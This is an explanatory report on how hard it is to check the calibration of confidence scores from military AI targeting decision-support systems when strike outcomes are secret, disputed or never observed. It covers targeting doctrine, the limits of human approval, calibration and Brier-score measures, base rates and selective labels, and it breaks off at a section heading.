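# Checking the calibration of military targeting recommendations when outcomes are hidden

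## Targeting recommendations and the people who approve them

Armed forces use decision-support software to help them decide what to attack. The software analyses data and recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. A targeting recommendation is an output that names a person, object or place as a possible military target, and it often carries a confidence score. The score is calibrated if recommendations scored at 90% turn out to be right about 90% of the time. A weather service can check its forecasts this way because everybody sees whether it rained. In war, the outcome may be secret, disputed or never observed, so the same check is difficult and sometimes impossible.

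### What the software takes in and puts out

NATO's manual on joint targeting, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target broadly, to include any area, structure, object, person or group of people against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability. The United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower. Systems that recommend targets draw on drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted communications, phone locations and written reports. One US command's deployment of Maven, the Pentagon's main system of this kind, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

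The simplest output is a detection. An image-recognition model draws a box around something in a video feed that resembles a vehicle or a launcher, and an analyst looks at the picture and confirms or corrects the label. Other systems flag a person because data on that person's daily habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An analyst has no comparable picture for checking a correlation of this kind.

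More elaborate systems combine many such findings. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an illustrative case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask a system for targets in an area. It merges intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts about unusual troop movements, and it returns a ranked list. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian property. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft and weapons already nearby. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the collateral damage estimate changes.

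The figures on such a screen mean different things. A confidence score concerns a factual question, such as whether the vehicles are missile launchers. A rank usually also reflects the target's importance to the commander's plan, so a headquarters that analysts are only fairly sure about may rank above a truck they are certain of. The collateral damage estimate depends on the weapon, so it can double even if nothing about the target has changed. Calibration here refers to the confidence score, and it is meaningful only once someone has defined what counts as being right.

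### How it differs from an autonomous weapon

According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), the United States defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Blanchard and Bruun say the main difference between these weapons and decision-support systems is how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Autonomous weapons operate during the attack itself, whereas decision-support systems can help to choose the target, plan the strike, track the target and assess the damage afterwards.

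In practice, the line between software that recommends targets and a weapon that fires by itself can depend on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air defence system. In manual mode the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has picked out, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself, using the same hardware and detection. The distinction still matters legally because the main US directive in this area, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not to software that only recommends.

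### From candidate to damage assessment

Armed forces organise targeting as a cycle. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, which may overlap or repeat. The table lists the phases, and its last column shows what a record could capture in each.

| Phase | What happens | Who reviews | What a record could capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims, priorities and criteria for identifying targets | The commander | The criteria that a correct target must meet |
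| 2. Target development | Analysts open a file on a candidate and gather intelligence | Analysts; intelligence agencies if the commander asks; a validation board | Rejections and the reasons for them; later intelligence on the candidate |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to the target and estimate collateral damage | Trained and certified estimators | The estimate, for comparison with the harm done |
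| 4. Commander's decision | Staff present a ranked target list | The commander, with legal advice | Approval, amendment or refusal |
| 5. Execution | Forces find, locate, track and engage the target | Operators and the officer who authorises the strike | Whether the identification held up; why a crew broke off |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts estimate the effects | An assessment cell | Hit or miss, damage, harm to civilians |

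Most recommendations of new targets enter at the second phase, when a validation board checks that a candidate serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when it may use force. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. Intelligence agencies may also vet a candidate before validation, but under the doctrine this is optional, and the commander may proceed despite an agency's doubts. The doctrine reserves vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual civilian and military use, because vetting every target would exhaust the agencies' capacity.

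Targets that appear suddenly go through a faster process, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. At the "fix" step, sensors establish the target's exact location and operators positively identify it, which means identifying it by observing and analysing its characteristics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of intelligence as for planned targets, but accept that the force may know less detail before it attacks. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly all the steps, with a much shorter approval process.

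After the strike, analysts assess the damage in three stages. The first report usually relies on a single source, such as video from the weapon, and comes within one or two hours of the information arriving. It covers whether the weapon hit and what damage is visible. A second report, after four to six hours, uses all available sources to estimate whether the target can still function. The third covers the wider system the target belongs to, such as an air defence network. Analysts grade their confidence in the physical damage as confirmed, probable or possible. If they have no data, they usually leave the entry blank or mark it unknown, but they may instead enter a prediction based on the weapon's past performance. Such a prediction can help a commander plan, but it is not based on any observation of the strike.

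These reports mainly describe what the attack did to the target. A crew can confirm that a bomb destroyed a house without learning who lived there, so the damage report will look equally good whether or not the recommendation was correct. The assessment also covers collateral damage, which the doctrine defines as unintended harm to people or objects that would not be lawful targets. But if the force misidentified the intended target, that mistake can appear under this heading only after someone discovers it.

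### In the loop and on the loop

When a system has a human in the loop, no attack happens until a person approves it. When it has a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can stop it, but the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing.

Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* includes a human in the loop in its definition of a decision-support system. The system may propose a person as a target, but the operator makes the final decision. For weapons, having a human in the loop is partly a matter of choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide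 whether it engages. Horowitz points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to common belief.

Military leaders often cite human approval as the safeguard. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the war with Iran, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Cooper also said AI tools had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but they don't show how much the person can find out before deciding.

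Suppose an officer must decide on 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which allows two minutes for each. The screen shows a name, a photograph, a point on a map and a score of 92%. The underlying intercepts are in another database, and a proper search there takes twenty minutes, so checking every case would take eighty hours. The officer approves whatever does not look plainly wrong. Every strike still formally requires approval, but in effect the system's selection goes ahead unless the officer happens to notice a reason to stop it, so the officer's role is very close to being on the loop.

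Giving the officer more time would only partly help. If the screen shows only the material that led the software to its recommendation, the officer would have no independent ground for disagreeing, however long they studied it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make this point when they argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a "passive approver". Neither work measures how often this happens, and it can't be inferred from the formal rule, which is the same for an officer who investigates and one who approves without checking.

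### What exactly is the recommendation about?

A recommendation to strike can depend on the answers to several questions, and a single score can easily make them hard to tell apart. One is whether the system has labelled an object correctly, for example as a missile launcher rather than a fuel truck. Another is whether a person is a combatant, which is harder to determine because it depends on the person's role and conduct, and a photograph may show neither.

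Even if the person is a combatant, they may be somewhere else at the time of the strike. Some systems assess only whether a target is present. Blanchard and Bruun cite an Israeli one that reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when an already chosen target reaches a given place. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a phone belongs to a combatant and, if it does, an 80% chance that the combatant is now in the house with it. The chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. An officer who sees only "90%" beside the address may mistake it for the chance that the combatant is inside.

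A target's score does not determine whether an attack would be lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises international humanitarian law as requiring distinction, proportionality and precautions. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. A combatant may have the same score alone on a road as in a crowded apartment block, but an attack could be lawful on the road and unlawful in the apartment block.

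Weighing expected deaths against military advantage is a judgement, so a score cannot settle it, and there is no hidden fact for the software to detect. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC maintained that people must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out, and that the law binds the people who use a system, not the system. In US doctrine on collateral damage, the Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly rule out deciding on a strike solely by a numerical process or solely on estimated casualties. Whether a strike was lawful depends largely on what the attacker knew or should have found out at the time, so learning the truth about the target afterwards does not settle the question. A strike can be lawful even if it was a mistake, or unlawful even if the target was a combatant.

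### Truth, records of the truth, and errors

Each factual question has a right answer, called the ground truth, even if nobody knows it. For example, the person recommended as a target either was or was not a combatant. A reference standard is the procedure people use to decide what the truth was, such as a post-strike assessment or an on-site investigation. The reference standard can be wrong, and any check of a score compares the score with the standard, never directly with the ground truth.

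A false positive is a recommendation of something that is not a valid target, such as a civilian whom the system has classed as a combatant. A false negative is a valid target that the system did not recommend. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 are combatants. If a system names 80 people, of whom 60 are combatants, it has produced 20 false positives and 40 false negatives. Raising the score required for a recommendation will usually reduce false positives and increase false negatives.

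Now suppose the system gave all 80 people a score of 90%, and the force attacked every one of them. Only 60 of the 80, or 75%, were combatants, so the scores were 15 percentage points too high. But the post-strike reports wrongly list 12 of the 20 civilians as combatants, which raises the recorded share to 72 out of 80, or 90%, and makes the system appear perfectly calibrated. The 40 combatants the system missed appear in neither count because nobody examined them.

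The central problem in checking calibration is that each score must be compared with the truth about the person or object it concerned, which is often unavailable in war. Often nobody finds out whether a rejected recommendation was correct. If an officer approves one, the strike may destroy the evidence, and the assessment that follows mainly covers damage. Even when an investigator establishes who was hit, the armed force may keep the finding secret or another party may dispute it. Meanwhile, the officer with two minutes per case has little to rely on except the score. The question is how much one can learn from such incomplete and fallible records about whether the score deserves that reliance, and what one would have to assume to conclude anything more.

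## What calibration means and how it is measured

A system's scores are calibrated if, for each score s, the share of recommendations with that score that are correct equals s. In symbols,

P(correct | score = s) = s

where P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The definition applies to groups of recommendations, because any single one is either right or wrong. If a strike on a target with a score of 90% turns out to have been a mistake, that alone does not show that the score was too high, since one in ten such recommendations should be wrong.

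### Comparing scores with results

Suppose investigators have managed to establish the truth about 1,000 recommendations from a system that uses only three scores.

| Score | Recommendations | Correct | Share correct | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 70% | None |
| 0.5 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 points too low |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the system is overconfident at 0.9, where its point lies below the diagonal, and underconfident at 0.5, where its point lies above it. The direction of the error is hard to guess in advance. Bahi (2026) notes in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* that image classifiers are typically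 overconfident, whereas models that classify items partly by their links to other items are often underconfident.

The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and share correct, weighted by how many recommendations have each score. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Real systems produce many different scores, so analysts first sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 1.0. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, cautions that binning tends to make the error look smaller than it is, because opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. For example, a bin might hold 100 recommendations scored at 0.82, of which 92 are correct, and 100 scored at 0.98, of which 88 are correct. The average score is 0.90 and 90% of the recommendations are correct, so the measured error is zero even though both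 scores are off by 10 percentage points.

All such measures require someone to decide which recommendations were correct, and people may disagree. Dogah took images and sentence pairs that many people had labelled, and adjusted models' confidence to fit a single label for each item. The adjusted models matched the spread of people's answers less well than models fitted to that spread. The shortfall was small for images but much larger for sentence pairs, where people had to judge whether one sentence followed from the other. Analysts may similarly agree about a photograph of a truck and disagree about an intercepted conversation. But a person either is or is not a combatant, so disagreement among analysts is a sign of a weak reference standard. Matching the spread of their opinions would not calibrate a score to the truth.

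### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score measures calibration together with discrimination, which is the ability to separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the recommendation was correct and 0 if it was not. A lower Brier score is better. A recommendation with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has no incentive to exaggerate, because stating 70% gives the best expected result.

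Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance is o(1 − o), where o is the overall share correct. It measures how mixed the outcomes are. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the share correct at each score and o. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each score and the share correct at that score. In the table above, 73% of the recommendations are correct overall, and the sum is 0.197 − 0.006 + 0.007 = 0.198. A system that gave every recommendation a score of 73% would get 0.197, which is slightly better. The three scores carry some information, but their calibration error adds more to the sum than their discrimination subtracts.

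A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing targets. In the hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 are combatants. A system that gives every adult a 10% chance of being a combatant is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them are. It has no discrimination, because it gives combatants and other adults the same probability. Its Brier score is 0.09.

Suppose another system gives every combatant a score of 0.6 and every civilian a score of 0.5. It ranks every combatant above every civilian, but it is badly calibrated, because everyone with a score of 0.6 is a combatant and nobody with a score of 0.5 is. Its Brier score is 0.241, much worse than that of the useless system that gives everyone 10%. Someone who knew the outcomes could easily repair the new system by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0, whereas no relabelling could help the useless one. An armed force that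 cannot observe outcomes can't correct its scores in this way. Because two systems can differ like this in how repairable they are, the parts of the Brier score are worth reporting separately.

### Calibration within subgroups

The share of recommendations that are correct at a given score is an average, and it can hide large differences between kinds of cases. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. A reliability diagram would show perfect calibration at that score. But suppose 800 of the cases are familiar, such as vehicles in open country that resemble the system's training images, and 760 of these (95%) are correct. The other 200 are unfamiliar, such as vehicles under trees or netting, and only 140 of these (70%) are correct. The unfamiliar cases are a fifth of the total but account for 60 of the 100 errors. An officer whose sector has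 only unfamiliar cases would see scores of 0.9 on recommendations that are wrong 30% of the time.

Calibration within subgroups is a stricter requirement:

P(correct | score = s, group = g) = s

for every score s and every group g that matters. To meet it here, the system would have to give the familiar cases a score of 0.95 and the unfamiliar ones 0.70. Both sets of scores are calibrated overall, but the change would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.080, because the new scores distinguish between safer and riskier cases.

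Checking this is hard because small groups provide little evidence. Suppose investigators know the outcomes of only ten unfamiliar cases, all scored at 90%. If the true rate is 70%, there is about a 15% chance that at least nine will be correct, so the group may look properly calibrated. If the true rate is 90%, there is about a 7% chance that three or more will be wrong, so a properly calibrated group may look bad. Detecting smaller errors takes far more data. Investigators would need about 300 known outcomes from a group scored at 90% to have an 80% chance of detecting that its true rate is 85%, at the conventional 5% significance level.

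The number of groups also grows quickly. Five regions, four types of target and three main sources of intelligence make 60 combinations, so 1,000 known outcomes would give an average of about 17 each, before any division by score. If investigators test all 60 at the 5% threshold, about three will appear miscalibrated by chance even if all are calibrated. It helps to name the important groups before looking at the results, but no list can be complete. A system that passes for every region may still fail for one type of vehicle within a region.

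### Precision and the base rate

Precision, the share of recommended targets that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of true targets in the whole population examined. Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 3%, or 30,000, are combatants. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the combatants, or 27,000 people. Its specificity is 95%, meaning it correctly leaves 95% of the 970,000 civilians unflagged, but it wrongly flags the other 5%, or 48,500 people. Of the 75,500 people flagged in total, only about 36% are combatants.

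The same results produce four different figures that somebody might call the system's accuracy.

| Question | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of combatants did it flag? (sensitivity) | 30,000 combatants | 90% |
| What share of civilians did it leave alone? (specificity) | 970,000 civilians | 95% |
| What share of all people did it classify correctly? | 1,000,000 people | 94.9% |
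| What share of the people it flagged are combatants? (precision) | 75,500 flagged people | 35.8% |

A claim that a system is "90% accurate" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what the 90% is a percentage of. This also applies to the 90% figure reported for Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants. The share of all people classified correctly is especially misleading when targets are rare. A system that never flagged anyone would score 97% on that measure here.

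For an officer deciding whether to approve a recommendation, the relevant figure is precision. It follows from the other quantities by Bayes' rule:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same system would have a precision of about 89% if the base rate were 30%, and about 5% if it were 0.3%. To reach a precision of 90% at the original base rate of 3%, the system would need a specificity of about 99.7%, which means it could wrongly flag only 3,000 of the 970,000 civilians.

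The base rate also affects calibration. Suppose the developers test this system on a set of files in which half the people are combatants. Its precision there is about 95%, so they give every person it flags a score of 95%, which is calibrated for the test set. When an armed force uses the system on the whole population, only 36% of the people it flags are combatants, but the screen still shows 95%. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so the error comes entirely from the different base rate. The force could correct for this if it knew how many combatants were in the population, but in many conflicts that number is uncertain.

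### How well calibrated are intelligence analysts?

Human analysts also assign probabilities to facts they cannot observe directly. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 CIA essay by Sherman Kent, gives an example similar to a targeting recommendation. A briefer identifies an installation as a military airfield from convincing but circumstantial evidence. Kent judges that the evidence makes the case about 90% of the way, which is why the briefer said "almost certainly". In a survey published by the CIA, analysts and policy officers also most often gave 90% as the meaning of that phrase.

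*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203, now gives US intelligence agencies an official scale with seven bands: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). Kent's judgement about the airfield would now be "very likely". The bands allow only a coarse check of calibration, because one analyst's "very likely" judgements could be right 82% of the time and another's 94%, and both would fit the scale.

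ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an event or development, while confidence concerns the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence. In this vocabulary, the confidence score a targeting system displays is a likelihood. The score alone would not show whether a 90% was based on five independent sources or a single informant.

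Checking whether analysts' probabilities are calibrated requires recording them and finding out what happened. Mandel and Barnes report that intelligence organisations seldom do this, partly because analysts rarely use numbers and partly because nobody routinely tracks the outcomes. Their study used internal reports by 15 Canadian analysts covering the Middle East and Africa from March 2005 to December 2011. The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts, of which 1,943 had a numerical probability. Outside experts then judged whether each predicted event had occurred, and could do so unambiguously for 1,562 forecasts. The main analysis covered 1,514 after further exclusions.

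The results were good, with about 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance in outcomes (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Discrimination accounted for 76% of the variance. The typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. Events they gave a 75% probability, for example, tended to happen more than 75% of the time.

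In the same study, senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in underconfidence. Underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those more important to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts followed a norm of caution when the stakes were high. They then tested a correction that moved each probability to a more extreme point on the scale, such as from 75% to 90%, which reduced the typical gap to 4.6 points. But it also moved 90% to 100%, which would be dangerous in targeting because it would remove any sign of doubt. They advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

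*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a reply to the study, questions how far the result extends. Almost all the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The experts also rated each question's difficulty after the event, when hindsight could have influenced them. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that neither this study nor their own research has shown that analysts are typically well calibrated. Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, answers part of this objection. In the 2,013 further forecasts they could code, they again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that easy topics were the main explanation.

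The Canadian study shows that secret judgements can be scored years later, but under conditions that targeting rarely offers. Whether a government started a war or a president won an election usually becomes public knowledge, and the analysts did not act on their own forecasts. Even so, about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to score. When Mandel and Barnes included these, coding unknown outcomes as 0.5 and partial ones as 0.25 or 0.75, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. This small rise is only partly reassuring, because the coding limits how much a wrong forecast can raise the score. A forecast of 100% adds 0.25 to the total if the outcome is coded as 0.5, but would add 1 if the event were known not to have happened.

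### Is "near certainty" a probability?

Some strike policies state the required level of certainty in words. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) governed US strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Except in extraordinary circumstances, it required "near certainty" that an identified high-value target was the lawful target and was present at the strike location, and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The passages that set this standard give no percentage. The Trump administration later replaced the policy. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* describes reports that the new version required only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present but kept "near certainty" for avoiding civilian casualties.

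Phrases such as "near certainty" can be read roughly as probabilities. The ODNI scale defines both "nearly certain" and "almost certain" as 95–99%, though nothing indicates that the drafters of the strike policy had this scale in mind. If officials were 95% sure of the target's identity, 95% sure of the location and 95% sure that no civilians would be harmed, and these judgements were independent, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. Even with near certainty on each point, about one strike in seven could therefore go wrong on at least one of them.

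*Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (Corn, 2012) argues for defined standards of proof by analogy with US law on police searches, where officers need more information to justify a more serious intrusion. As Schmitt and Schauss (2019) summarise the proposal in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, "reasonable suspicion" would be enough to attack apparent military personnel and equipment. Attacks on normally civilian objects would need "probable cause", and attacks on civilians taking part in hostilities would need a "preponderance" of the evidence. Unconventional targets outside active hostilities would require something like "clear and convincing" proof. These standards are ranked by strictness, and lawyers commonly take preponderance to mean more likely than not, but not every standard comes with a percentage.

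The other answer is that the legal test is whether the attacker acted reasonably, which no fixed probability can capture. The US military defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target, and Israel stated that it applied the same standard in Gaza in 2014. Just Security quotes Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, who objects to the phrase "reasonable certainty" because it suggests a set amount of evidence. In his view, a senior commander with time and ample intelligence may need something close to certainty, while a soldier who must decide quickly with few sources may need much less. On this reading, two attackers could both meet the standard with very different chances of being right.

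Schmitt and Schauss also reject a fixed threshold, but they do include probability in their account. They propose that an attack is justified if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the weight of the harm from a misidentification, multiplied by the probability of that harm. In a simplified case, a strike is sure to kill the person it hits, and killing the right person is sure to have the intended effect. If V is the value of that effect, H the weight of the harm and p the probability that the identification is correct, the condition becomes V × p > H × (1 − p), or

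p > H / (V + H)

If a commander gives the harm four times the weight of the target's value, p must exceed 80%. A score of 90% passes this test, but if only 70% of recommendations with that score are correct, as with the unfamiliar vehicles described earlier, the attack actually fails and the commander cannot tell. The formula could also permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, because the threshold falls to 20% if the target is worth four times as much as the harm. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically and accept that an attacker may never rely on mere speculation. They contrast their approach with that of the legal scholar Adil Haque, who would require at least a reasonable belief, supported by decisive evidence, that the person is a combatant.

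Merriam is persuasive about "reasonable certainty", because its meaning changes with the circumstances. "Near certainty" is closer to a probability, since the 2013 policy applied it to specific factual claims that could turn out true or false. For example, before a US strike in January 2015, officials reached near certainty on two points after hundreds of hours of surveillance, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015*. They were right that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound but wrong that no civilians would be harmed. The strike killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Earnest explained that al-Qaeda works hard to hide hostages. If the captors never let them be seen, surveillance would look the same whether or not they were inside, so more hours would add little.

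One failure cannot show that the officials were overconfident. Even if such assessments are right 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance of at least one failure in 20 independent strikes. An armed force could still count how often its "near certainty" assessments were right, whatever the phrase means in law. It would need to know the outcomes of some fifty or sixty strikes to distinguish a true rate of 95% from one of 85% with reasonable reliability. US intelligence agencies took until April to conclude with high confidence that the January strike had killed Weinstein.

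## Outcomes that are never seen, or seen only after a strike

US officials learned within three months that their January 2015 strike had killed two hostages. For many other recommendations, nobody learns the outcome, or only one side does. An outcome can be hidden in four ways, which differ in who can still check the score.

| State of the outcome | Who can check the score | What this prevents |
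|---|---|---|
| Known but classified | The armed force and people with clearance | Courts, researchers and the public cannot verify the force's accuracy figures |
| Known but disputed | Each party, using its own record | The parties cannot agree on a figure |
| Never observed | Nobody, unless someone investigates later | The force cannot tell whether it was right to reject a recommendation |
| Destroyed by the strike | Nobody, unless evidence survives elsewhere | The force cannot confirm whom or what it hit |

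Secrecy is the least serious of these obstacles for the force itself. A force that has kept each score alongside what it later found out can draw a complete reliability diagram without publishing it. But a contractor who isn't cleared to see those findings can't use them to correct the scores.

When parties dispute whether targets were valid, the calibration result depends on whose record one uses. Suppose a force and a group of outside investigators review the same 100 strikes, all on targets with a score of 90%. They agree that 65 of the targets were valid and 10 were not, but the force counts the remaining 25 as valid and the investigators count them as civilian. The score then matches the force's total of 90 valid targets but is 25 points too high if the investigators' total of 65 is correct. Real disputes over casualties are often messier, since the parties may also disagree about how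 many people died.

When a force rejects a recommendation, the person usually stays alive and the evidence remains, but nobody has a reason to look for it. A strike can destroy the phone and documents and kill the person who could have explained them. Witnesses, earlier recordings or an armed group's own lists may still establish whether that person was a combatant. A case can also move from one category to another, for example when a government declassifies a finding and others then contest it.

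### Selective labels

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases someone chose to act on. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges tend to detain the people they consider risky, so the released defendants are not a random sample.

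A model trained or tested on such records answers a different question from the one its users are asking. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the difference in symbols. Applied to targeting, the quantity of interest is

P(correct | score = s)

but the records give only

P(correct | score = s, someone acted on the case and verified it).

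The accuracy of the recommendations that lead to strikes can differ widely from the accuracy of all recommendations. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations a score of 90%. The reviewing officer also has an informant's reports, which the software never received, and uses them to approve 60 recommendations, of which 57 are right, and reject 40, of which 16 are right. Investigators later verify every strike and find that 95% of the targets were valid, so the score looks slightly too low. But only 73 of the 100 recommendations were right, so the score was 17 points too high.

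The officer's skill makes the record misleading by keeping most of the software's errors out of it. If the force concluded from the 95% that the officer's review was unnecessary and struck everything with a score of 90%, its precision would fall to 73%.

Researchers in other fields have described the same problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, 2026) warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most. Some lenders test credit scores only on applicants who received loans, which Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021) call potentially "highly misleading". D'Amour (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025) writes that the evaluation data come from the same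 decision system that people are trying to improve.

Courts reliably record whether a released defendant turns up, but a force may approve a strike and never learn who was there. A case therefore enters the record only if the force approves the strike and someone later verifies who was there. Investigators may reach only the sites that are safe to visit, or only those where somebody has complained, and either kind of selection can distort the record.

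### Do the records determine calibration?

The case for saying that they don't has three premises:

1. Calibration is a relation between scores and outcomes.
2. People record outcomes only for cases that they chose partly by score.
3. Nothing in the data fixes the outcomes of the other cases.

If all three are true, the records cannot determine whether the scores are calibrated.

Calibration relates scores to outcomes, but its definition doesn't settle which cases should count. A commander might care only about recommendations that led to strikes. Excluding the rejected ones reduces the number of unknown outcomes but doesn't eliminate them. If a force carries out 600 strikes and investigators check 300 of them, finding 270 valid targets, the share of valid targets among all 600 could still be anywhere from 45% to 95%. A figure based only on strikes also reflects the combined performance of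 the software and its reviewers, so it would not help an officer decide how far to trust a score before making a choice.

The way people choose cases can bias a calibration check, but choosing by score alone does not bias it for the scores covered. Suppose a force strikes every target with a score of 80% or more and none below, and investigators verify every strike. The force would know how well calibrated the scores of 80% and above are, but would know nothing about the lower ones. Bias arises when people choose among cases with the same score using other information about whether the target was correctly identified.

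Statisticians often deal with this by assuming that, among cases with similar files, recommendations with known outcomes are right as often as those with unknown outcomes. Coston and colleagues call the selection of cases unconfounded when this holds. Liu and colleagues call the outcomes "missing at random" and show that the assumption allows exact estimates where there would otherwise be only a range. The assumption is hard to accept in targeting because armed forces justify human approval partly on the ground that officers know things the software does not. If that is true, approved and rejected cases with identical files will differ.

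Reweighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of selection. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable, giving the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A no-strike list has a similar effect. If a system wrongly recommends buildings on the list, the force never strikes them, so there are no outcomes for that group to reweight.

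The most important premise is that the observed data do not determine the hidden outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) supports this with two imaginary worlds that produce identical records. In both, investigators observe a quarter of the outcomes, half of them positive and half negative. One predictor always answers "no" and another always answers "yes", so each is wrong in half of the observed cases. In the first world, every hidden outcome is negative, so the "no" predictor is wrong in an eighth of all cases and the "yes" predictor in seven eighths. In the second, every hidden outcome is positive, and these figures are reversed. Investigators cannot tell from the records alone which world they are in.

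More data of the same kind would not help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that as the sample grows, the measured error approaches the error rate among the labelled cases, which generally differs from the rate among all cases. A force with 100,000 recommendations would have a more precise estimate of the first rate but still not know the second.

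Some calibration errors can be detected without seeing any outcomes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) uses logical relations between a system's answers to prove that its calibration error is at least a certain size. For example, if a system gives each of 500 people a 70% chance of being a combatant and, in answer to a separate question, a 50% chance of being a civilian, its answers add up to 120%. Everyone is one or the other, so the true shares must add up to 100%, and at least one of the two scores must be off by 10 points or more. But a system can pass this test and still be badly calibrated. One that answered 70% and 30% would pass even if all 500 people were civilians.

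Strike records therefore can't directly establish the calibration of all recommendations, but they still rule out some possible values.

### Bounds on precision

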